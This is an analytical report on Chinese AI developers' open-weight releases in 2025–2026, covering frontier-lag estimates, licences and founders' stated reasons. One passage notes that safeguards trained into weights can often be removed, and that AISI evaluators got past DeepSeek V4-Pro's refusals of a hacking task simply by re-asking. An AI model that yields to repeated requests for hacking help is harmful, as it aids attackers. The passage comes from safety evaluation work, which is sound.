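# Will Chinese AI Developers Keep Releasing Model Weights as They Approach the Frontier?

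## Open weights, the Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access to them, while many Chinese developers release theirs for download. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, surprised the industry with an open-weight model that could reason through hard problems, and since then Chinese developers have published most of the strongest open-weight models in the world. The case for releasing weights may weaken as Chinese models catch up with the best American ones, because a more capable model is worth more money and can do more damage in the wrong hands.

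### What a developer publishes

A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces good output. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of April 2026, describes them as the numerical parameters that capture what a model has learned. A developer that publishes a model uploads the files holding the weights, a description of how they fit together, and the table that converts text into the units the model reads. Free software can then run the model from these files.

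Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI put the model's weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per weight, they take up about 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is much harder than storing it because, although it uses only about 104 billion weights for any one piece of text, the whole set normally has to sit in fast memory. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Most users of the largest models therefore rent them from a third-party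 host, a company that runs another developer's open-weight model and sells access to it.

Someone who holds a model's weights can do several things that a paying customer of a closed model cannot. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists some of them. The holder can run the model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer, and pays only for computing. The developer cannot change or retire the holder's copy. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular job. The American coding company Cursor did this kind of thing commercially. As Thorbecke recounts, it revealed in March 2026 that it had partly built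 its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Unless the licence forbids it, the holder can also pass the original or altered model on to others.

The same freedom makes publication irreversible, so a Chinese developer or the Chinese government can stop future releases but cannot recall weights that are already public. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them with filters, ban users or switch the model off. These measures work only because the model runs on machines that the developer or a partner controls. After publication, copies sit on private systems that nobody monitors. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, and AISI points out that people with access to the weights can often remove them easily. AISI's testers did not need to remove them from DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, which occasionally refused a hacking task,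 because they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Open weights are easily confused with API access and open source. An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a model on someone else's computers and get answers back without ever seeing the weights. Many developers sell API access to a model and also let people download it. "Open source" in the strict sense requires the developer to release not only the weights but also the training code and information about the training data, so that others could understand and rebuild the model. Hardly any leading Chinese release meets that standard, but Chinese firms and officials routinely say "open source" when they mean open weights. Webster reads Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for the world to "encourage open source and openness" as referring to open weights, though the phrase is older than today's language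 models and has a broader meaning.

Open weights can come with licence restrictions. Moonshot allows people to use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Metro Libre reports two conditions. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

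### The developers

The Chinese firms that matter here differ in who pays for them, which affects how long they can afford to give models away.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and became famous while selling very little. Webster argues that other Chinese start-ups learned from its success how much attention an open release could bring them from investors and recruits.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are platform companies whose large existing businesses can pay for AI research and benefit from it. Alibaba, which runs online shops and a large cloud computing service, makes the Qwen models. Thorbecke credits Qwen with more than half of all open-model downloads worldwide, but by April 2026 Alibaba had also released three proprietary models. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops the Hunyuan family. ByteDance, best known for TikTok, has kept its leading models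 closed throughout.

Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups whose main business is AI. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and is aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and has the longest record of the three. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces its releases back to August 2022. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late June its shares had risen more than 2,000%, KrASIA reports. MiniMax has also gone public, so both companies now answer to shareholders.

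Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars, joined the open-weight developers late. In April 2026 its MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models through the same tests and combines the results into one score. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was just behind.

Open-weight developers outside China are some way behind the Chinese ones. In November Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Inkling 2 Small, from the American firm Thinking Machines, at 31 on its index, which would make it the strongest open-weight model from outside China once its weights are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, probably on the same version of the index.

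### How far behind the frontier

The frontier is the capability of the world's best models at a given time. A model's distance from it can be expressed in points on a test or as a lag, which is how long ago the best closed models were at the level of today's best open ones. If the frontier is moving fast, the lag can be short even when the gap in ability is large. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

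The most careful general estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier edition, Epoch found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so open models had, if anything, fallen slightly further behind.

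The size of the lag depends a good deal on what counts as "not significantly better". Benchmark scores are noisy, and Epoch treats an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI's table gives it 151.6 points, with an uncertainty range from about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher in November 2025, so Kimi is at least five months behind on the best estimates. But the top of Kimi's range overlaps with the scores of models that came out the same week.

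Epoch gives two reasons why even its figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Leading closed laboratories also do not always release their best systems, so the true frontier may be further ahead than outsiders can measure. Estimates of the lag also depend on timing, because the lag is smallest on the day an open model comes out and grows until the next release. Epoch averages over all days, while most other estimates compare release dates.

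AISI has published a separate measurement of hacking ability. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack on their own. On one network, where the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

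AISI tested only two open models for this range and regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have underrated them a little. More importantly, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. It was unclear how quickly open models would repeat those jumps. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

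More recent estimates tend towards the longer end. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on hacking. GLM-5.3 was then the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A September test of visual reasoning, in which models looked at photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, found a lag of about seven months. Since Epoch and AISI use different tests, the October figure does not prove that the gap on hacking has widened since the summer. Still, the evidence as a whole makes six or seven months a better guess for autumn 2026 than three or four.

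Developers' own announcements suggest a much smaller distance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If other tests showed the same pattern, there would be almost no lag left. But Moonshot ran the comparison and chose which results to feature. The independent score of 46 from Artificial Analysis does not show how large the lag is, because measuring it requires closed models' scores on the same version of the index, which changes often. Kimi K2.6's score of 54 on the version in use in April, for example, can't be compared with that 46. Results for the previous model, Kimi K3, give some reason for caution. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested it and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 on hacking but far behind the leading American models.

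All these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. They track Chinese laboratories' progress only as long as the laboratories release the weights of their best models. If a laboratory kept the weights of its strongest model private, the measured lag would grow even though Chinese capability had not changed.

### Three versions of the question

"Will Chinese developers keep releasing their weights?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ.

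The question can be about whether an individual firm, such as Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek, will publish the weights of its flagship, the most capable general model it offers. ByteDance has long withheld its flagship's weights, and Alibaba has begun to hold models back. The firms have different finances and customers, so there is no reason to expect them all to make the same choice.

People who download models, and governments that worry about who else does, often care more about whether at least one Chinese firm near the frontier still publishes its weights than about whether any particular firm does. In the spring of 2026 Epoch AI gave Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an API, 149.1 points, slightly below the freely downloadable Kimi K2.6. The public therefore lost little from Alibaba's retreat, because a rival had published a model as good. Openness at this level can survive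 several firms ceasing to publish, and ending it quickly would take something that affected them all at once, such as a government order.

The remaining version of the question is whether the model a firm releases is the same as the one it sells. A firm can release the weights late, as Moonshot did when it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. It can also release a weaker model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data before releasing the weights. By the company's own figures, reported by Metro Libre, the final version solves 81% of the problems on one difficult hacking test, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. Or a firm can reserve some functions for chosen customers, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3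 when it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In each case the public gets less than the firm has, though the firm can truthfully say that it still releases open weights.

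## What Chinese developers have released and withheld since 2025

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of their main models throughout 2025 and 2026, though Moonshot and Z.ai have lately sold access to new models for up to two weeks before publishing the weights. Alibaba mostly kept its largest models closed, although it released the weights of one in August 2026 before withholding those of the next in November. ByteDance did not release the weights of any of its leading models.

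### DeepSeek

R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, has 685 billion parameters, or weights. DeepSeek's next new design, V4, came out on 24 April 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that the company published preview versions of V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. V4 Pro was then the largest open-weight model available, followed by Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion parameters and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at 754 billion.

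V4.1 Flash followed on 10 September. DeepSeek (2026) called it the smallest model of a new family but said it outperformed V4 Pro, which the company began to phase out. DeepSeek's download page offers the weights under the MIT licence. The company updated the model on 17 October and made the new version available for download the same day on the same terms, according to Exame's *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas* (2026).

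DeepSeek promised the larger V4.1 Pro in September without giving a date, and by early December it had apparently not appeared as either a service or a download. A user's post on the news site Ifeng (凤凰网), *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), claimed on 8 November that DeepSeek was already testing the model on a share of its traffic. The main evidence was a developer's private set of 50 tasks, of which the V4 Pro service passed 32, against 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had announced that from 14 September it would answer all V4 Pro requests with V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro launched, so the developer may have been measuring V4.1 Flash.

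Later reports give no sign that V4.1 Pro has launched. At the end of November, Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* still called V4 Pro DeepSeek's frontier model. A few days later, *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报), named V4.1 Flash as the model handling DeepSeek's large-scale user traffic on Huawei chips. V4.1 Pro is therefore late, but DeepSeek is not selling it while keeping its weights private, which is the kind of withholding that matters here.

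### Moonshot, Z.ai and the others

Moonshot now sells access to a new model first and publishes the weights afterwards. It launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. On 19 July, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*, customers could use it only through Moonshot's app and API, although the company had promised the weights. Moonshot released them around the end of the month. It did the same with K3.1 Pro in the autumn, selling access before publishing the weights.

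Z.ai's record is more mixed. In the spring of 2026 it launched GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* used this launch, among other cases, to argue that the whole industry was moving to closed models. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), citing the American standards agency NIST, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and made its weights available two weeks later. Z.ai thus added a closed model without ending its open releases.

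Tencent's position is less clear. In April, ChinaTalk described its flagship Hunyuan models as closed and available only through Tencent's cloud. Tencent launched their successor, Hy4, in early November, after reducing the model's hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson, who reported this for Bloomberg, do not say whether the public can download Hy4, so it is not good evidence either way. The search company Baidu was also keeping its flagship, ERNIE 5.0, closed as of April, although it had opened older generations.

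MiniMax published its H3 video model but kept on its own servers some parts that affect the quality of the finished video. ByteDance has stayed closed in video as well as language, and ChinaTalk counts ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 among the proprietary video models that can compete with any in the world.

### Alibaba's closed flagships

Accounts differ on when Alibaba began to withhold its best models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates the change to September 2025 and the launch of Qwen3-Max, which it describes as Alibaba's first major model without open weights. In April 2026, shortly after Alibaba launched Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus without weights, ChinaTalk and Thorbecke both treated the change as recent.

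Alibaba had been withholding its largest language models since at least 2024. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article by Tencent's technology news service republished on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), traces two parallel lines of Qwen models, one open and the other made up of larger, closed "Max" models. Alibaba offered Qwen-Max-0428 in 2024 only through its chat service and API. It did the same with Qwen2.5-Max in 2025, which it compared with its own open model, Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3-Max may have attracted more attention because, as kv.by's *Alibaba выпустила флагманскую ИИ-модель Qwen-3 Max* reported at the time, it was Alibaba's first model with more than a trillion parameters.

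So the closures of spring 2026 were new mainly in their breadth. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba launched three closed models within three days: Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media; Qwen3.6-Plus, which is meant to work as an agent; and an image generator. Alibaba had released the weights of its original image model. It now said it would keep releasing models in "developer-friendly sizes" but reserve the most capable versions for paying customers.

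Four months later Alibaba did the opposite with Qwen3.8-Max. It previewed the model in mid-July and put the finished version on sale on 3 August, saying that the weights would follow the next week. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* notes that no Max model had been open before. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports that ModelScope, Alibaba Cloud's model-sharing site, announced the release of the weights late on 12 August, which is why some accounts give the 13th. Qwen's Hugging Face page lists them as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which stands for 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active at a time.

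Qwen3.8-Max was Alibaba's best model at the time. It became the highest-ranking Chinese model for text on Arena.AI, a site where people compare models' answers, according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark*. Alibaba said the model ranked fifth in the world overall on the site (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Alibaba unveils 'largest, most capable' AI model Qwen3.8-Max*).

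Alibaba again withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November. Ding and Anderson reported the launch and the missing weights but did not name the model. Another Bloomberg report, carried in The Straits Times as *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, identifies it. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* confirms that it is closed and gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its open predecessor. Alibaba promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models.

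The August release was Alibaba's only exception to its usual practice over the period, and the company returned to that practice with Qwen4-Max.

### The record in a table

A dash means that the source in the last column does not give the detail. Sizes are total parameters.

| Model | Offered as a service | Weights published | Licence | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | January 2025 | – | 685 billion | The Decoder |
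| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | Same day | MIT | 1.6 trillion | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | Same day | MIT | 552 billion | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Pro | No launch found by 3 December 2026 | None | – | – | DeepSeek, 联合早报 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | None | Closed | Over 1 trillion | Jordamøn, kv.by |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-Omni | Around 1 April 2026 | None | Closed | – | Jordamøn |
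| Alibaba Qwen3.6-Plus | Around 1 April 2026 | None | Closed | – | Jordamøn |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, text-only version | Alibaba's own, with conditions | 2.4 trillion | The Decoder, 华尔街见闻 |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | None | Closed | 2.4 trillion | Mint |
| Z.ai GLM-5-Turbo | Spring 2026 | None | Closed | – | ChinaTalk |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | June 2026 | – | – | AISI |
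| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | About 28 August 2026 | – | – | EconoTimes |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Around the end of July 2026 | Moonshot's own, with conditions | 2.8 trillion | Avcıoğlu, 华尔街见闻 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Moonshot's own, with conditions | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot AI, TechNode |
| Tencent Hy4 | Early November 2026 | Unclear | – | – | Ding and Anderson |
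| MiniMax H3 (video) | – | By mid-August 2026, some parts withheld | – | – | 华尔街见闻 |
| Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 Pro | – | By the end of April 2026 | – | – | Artificial Analysis |
| ByteDance's leading models | Various | None | Closed | – | Thorbecke |

### Closing by degrees

Chinese firms have limited their releases in several ways without keeping all their weights private, and the public loses much more from some of these limits than from others.

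The most far-reaching way to withhold weights is to publish only the smaller models. Alibaba did this on 16 November 2026, when it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max and promised open versions of smaller related models. People who want a model for a laptop or a single server may hardly notice, because they could not have run a model of 2.4 trillion parameters anyway. The decision mainly affects cloud companies that would have hosted Qwen4-Max, researchers who study the strongest systems, and developers who would have fine-tuned it. If Alibaba's own coding tests are right, Qwen4-Max is also better at coding than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so nobody outside Alibaba would now be able to download the best Chinese coding model.

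Some firms still release the weights of their language models but withhold those of their image and video models. Alibaba released versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Wan video model under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence similar to MIT, and Jordamøn counts more than 30 million downloads for the two. Versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 were available only through its API. More than 100 developers supported a public request for the 2.5 weights, but Alibaba had not released them by 9 April 2026. Measurements of the gap between open and closed language models do not capture this change.

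Delays in releasing weights have so far had little effect on the public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 12 days after it began selling access. The wait was two weeks for GLM-5.3 and nine days for Qwen3.8-Max, or about three and a half weeks counting from Qwen's preview in July. Open models were already roughly six or seven months behind the frontier in autumn 2026, so another two weeks made little difference. The wait matters more to the developer, because every customer has to go through it during the weeks when interest is highest. A longer delay could be serious. A firm that waited six months would still be publishing its flagship, but the weights would be about a year behind the frontier when they were released.

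A narrower licence leaves the files available but limits what some companies may do with them. Alibaba released many Qwen3-generation models under Apache 2.0, but wrote a special licence for its August 2026 weights. According to 华尔街见闻, anyone may still use, change, host and sell the model or products based on it. However, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. A company that sells access to models or offers an AI work assistant needs Alibaba's permission for commercial use if its whole corporate group took in more than $50 million over 12 months.

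Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 sets similar conditions. A university or a small start-up can ignore them, but they matter because most people who use models of this size rent them from a host, and the larger hosts need permission. Alibaba could in principle refuse permission, which would leave its weights public but hard to rent from anyone else. There is no report that it has done so.

Finally, a firm can release a more limited model than the one it sells. The downloadable Qwen3.8 handles only text and always reasons before answering. The paid version can also read images, answer without reasoning first, take in about a million tokens (word fragments) by default and use Alibaba's built-in tools. The downloadable model's default limit is about 262,000 tokens, though users can extend it to about a million. 华尔街见闻 calls this practice common and cites MiniMax's H3 as another example. Moonshot's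 removal of hacking material from K3.1 Pro is a further example, although its purpose was different.

Alibaba combined these measures for Qwen3.8-Max, which came late, under a narrower licence and without some of its functions. Even so, a researcher in another country could download the core of Alibaba's best model in August 2026, but not the core of its successor in November. That difference matters far more to whether flagships stay open than a nine-day delay or a rule about displaying a name.

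### Two readings of spring 2026

Alibaba's closed launches around the start of April 2026 caused alarm because so many people depended on Qwen. By January, Qwen had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other model family, and developers had built 113,000 variants of it, according to Jordamøn. Two commentators drew opposite conclusions from the launches, which can now be compared with about eight months of later events.

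ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, argued that China's AI companies as a group were moving to closed models because they needed the money. It predicted that they would keep releasing small models and that some would still seek attention with open models that "aren't quite at the Chinese frontier". It added that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change the business reality for the other labs.

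Some of ChinaTalk's evidence was weak even then. ByteDance had never opened its leading models, so another closed one did not show that anything had changed. ChinaTalk also listed the flagships of Tencent and Baidu as closed, but it did not show that either firm had recently changed its policy on them. The remaining evidence of a turn toward closed models was Alibaba, whose Max models had long been closed, and one Turbo model from Z.ai.

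Events since ChinaTalk's article have mostly contradicted its expectation that commercial pressure would push Chinese developers towards closed flagships. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have together published the weights of seven of the models in the table, several of which were at the Chinese frontier. Kimi K3 was larger than any previous open model, and Qwen3.8-Max led the Chinese models on Arena.AI's text ranking in the same month that Alibaba released its weights. Commercial pressure may have worked more slowly than ChinaTalk expected, or the firms may have found ways to earn money without keeping the weights private.

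Qwen4-Max is the best evidence for ChinaTalk's view. In November Alibaba, whose open models are the most popular in the world, withheld the weights of its flagship while promising smaller open models, much as the newsletter had predicted. But Alibaba is only one company, and it has long tended to withhold its largest models.

Thorbecke replied to such fears in her Bloomberg column, arguing that Alibaba was not representative "just yet" and that Chinese laboratories might mix open and closed releases but were unlikely to give up open weights. She considered DeepSeek's next release the real test, and DeepSeek passed it on 24 April by releasing V4 Pro under the MIT licence. Moonshot and Z.ai also kept publishing their flagships. Her expectation of mixed releases fits Alibaba very well, and it also fits Z.ai, which kept Turbo closed but released GLM-5.2 openly.

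Her forecast has been more accurate than ChinaTalk's so far, but it was also safer. She said that firms may mix open and closed releases, which is compatible with almost any outcome short of a complete stop, including one where every flagship is closed and only small models are released openly. Her prediction that open Chinese systems would dominate for years cannot be tested yet. A reader who commented under ChinaTalk's article similarly agreed with the direction it predicted but expected a slow move towards a mixture, with China still releasing many more open models than the United States.

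Neither Thorbecke nor ChinaTalk foresaw that Alibaba would release the weights of a Max model in August. The Decoder suggested in July that Alibaba was partly trying to draw attention away from Kimi K3, which Moonshot was then still selling without weights. If so, a rival's launch helped persuade Alibaba to open a flagship it would normally have kept closed, and the same could happen again. Commentators were quick to generalise from the release, as they had been from the closures in April. On 3 August, Daily Sabah interpreted Qwen3.8-Max as a sign of Chinese commitment to open weights, but 15 weeks later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights.

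## The reasons Chinese developers give for releasing weights

Chinese AI leaders say that releasing weights helps them keep researchers, win users and undercut rivals, and some say they believe in it on principle. They rarely promise to release models they have not yet built. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has explained his reasons most fully, in an interview in July 2024 and at a meeting with investors in May 2026.

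The interview is public, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* translates it into English. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) dates the investor meeting to 20 May and describes a nearly four-hour recording of it that leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the recording is genuine, but it probably is, though speech-recognition software has garbled parts of the transcript. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the leak made Liang so angry that he paused a new funding round. Beliūnas finds the recording credible partly because the profit margin Liang describes matches one that DeepSeek published in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because a forger could have looked up the figure.

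### The practical reasons

Liang's most practical reason is that openness helps him keep his researchers. In 2024 he said that engineers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that contributing to open source earns a company respect. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* translates part of that answer as saying such a company "will have soft power". By 2026 he was telling investors that DeepSeek's one essential interest was to hold its team together, and that giving things away made the staff proud and more united.

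This reason should still apply at the frontier, though it may matter less there. Publishing the best model would bring its makers more recognition than publishing the fifth best. But a leading company can also attract researchers with high pay, plenty of computing power and the chance to work on the best model. OpenAI and Anthropic have built strong teams while keeping their weights private. Thorbecke writes that open-source software has also helped train AI researchers across China, but every Chinese employer benefits from that, so it gives a single company little reason to publish its own best model.

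Alibaba's Qwen team has talked more about users. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead, recalled why the team released a model with 1.8 billion weights. The team had built it for internal experiments, and in 2023 Lin thought it almost unusable. A junior colleague persuaded him to publish it because many students lacked the computing power to experiment on the 7-billion-weight version and needed something smaller to finish their degrees. Phone makers later asked for a model of 3 to 4 billion weights, and acquaintances from Korea and Pakistan told him they needed models that understood their languages. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his talk.

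Lin's examples are persuasive, but they are mostly about small models. A student who can't afford to experiment on a model with 7 billion weights gains nothing directly from a flagship with 2.4 trillion. Lin's reasons fit Alibaba's later policy of opening models in "developer-friendly sizes" and charging for the most capable ones. Alibaba could close its flagship without contradicting them, whether or not the model was at the frontier.

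Open weights also help Chinese companies win trust abroad, because a foreign company or government can keep its data out of China and look for flaws in the model. Thorbecke mentions that the Singapore government uses Qwen in its AI projects. This reason will probably matter more as models improve, because customers will want to use them for more sensitive work and will still hesitate to send that work to a Chinese company. But a developer could meet much of the demand by releasing the weights of a model slightly weaker than its flagship.

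Another reason is that outsiders improve the model or show the developer how to. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, gave an example at the same summit. After Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users reported that it could not program a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single request. Z.ai then collected many programming environments in which its next models could practise on realistic problems. Paying API customers could report such faults without having the weights, but outsiders need the weights to fine-tune a model or adapt it to new chips. That work is more useful to a developer that is behind and has few staff than to a leader, which has less to learn from outsiders and would reveal more to its rivals by releasing weights.

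Developers may also hope that their models will become a standard as others build on them. In 2024 Liang said he wanted other companies to build business and consumer products on DeepSeek's models so that DeepSeek could concentrate on research. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, makes a more commercial argument. According to Jordamøn, Wu says that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing, which Alibaba sells, for their finished products.

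Developers would rather build on a leading model than a trailing one, so this reason should get stronger at first as a company catches up. But Wu's version of it applies equally if the flagship is closed, because developers can start with a free small model and pay for the large one later. Once many companies depend on a family of models, its owner also has more to gain by charging for the best ones.

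Finally, open weights push down rivals' prices, because anyone with enough computers can sell access to the same model. Thorbecke asks how OpenAI can justify a valuation of $852 billion when Chinese companies give away technology that is nearly as good. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

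A follower loses little by driving prices down, since it can't charge much anyway, but a leader gives up the premium it could charge for the best model. Yao Shunyu, the principal AI researcher at Tencent, said at the January summit that many Americans will pay for the best model, perhaps $200 a month, when a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. The weaker model fails at more tasks, and its users don't know in advance which ones, so they have to spend time checking its work. Yao was not discussing open weights, but if he is right, giving away a flagship costs a developer much more once it is the best model available.

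### Conviction

Liang also says he believes in openness for its own sake. According to the Chinese transcript of the investor meeting, he said DeepSeek's vision itself requires open source. He contrasted DeepSeek with another company, whose name the transcript blanks out, that he thought had opened its models reluctantly.

Liang argues that AI might eventually account for a tenth of the economy, which he considers far too much for one company to keep. In his view, a company that wants 5% of the world's output will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until the share is too small to sustain a company. He concludes that restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to reach its goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.

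This is a good argument for low prices but not for publishing weights, because a company could also sell a closed model cheaply. Liang favors open weights because he sees no benefit in closing them. In 2024 he said that closed models give only temporary protection, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. In 2026 he added that competitors who download DeepSeek's models struggle to run them as cheaply as DeepSeek does, so they don't take its customers. He said he worried more that competitors would set the models up badly and make them look worse than they are.

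Conviction should change less than the other reasons when a developer takes the lead, because it does not depend on being behind. But it could change if someone else took control of the company, and outsiders can judge it only by what the company gives up. Liang told investors that he had chosen not to double DeepSeek's prices, although he estimated that doing so would nearly double its revenue because customers would buy almost as much. DeepSeek's licences are firmer evidence. The company has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk, without the conditions that Alibaba and Moonshot set for large companies.

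### Reasons that come from being behind

Liang and Tang both spoke as people who thought they were behind, and neither described what he would do with the best model in the world. Liang estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion weights at a time and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions, which he blamed on the shortage of chips. Tang warned that open releases might give Chinese developers a false sense of progress. He said that the best American models are mostly closed and that the gap might still be widening.

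Liang's plans could also give DeepSeek a reason to stop publishing weights. In The Low Down's translated *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he says DeepSeek builds its models first of all for its own use. He wants each model to help his researchers build the next one faster, and he expects this could eventually make progress much less steady. DeepSeek loses little of its advantage by publishing models that give researchers only modest help, but publishing one that could greatly speed up AI research would give the same help to every rival with enough computing power.

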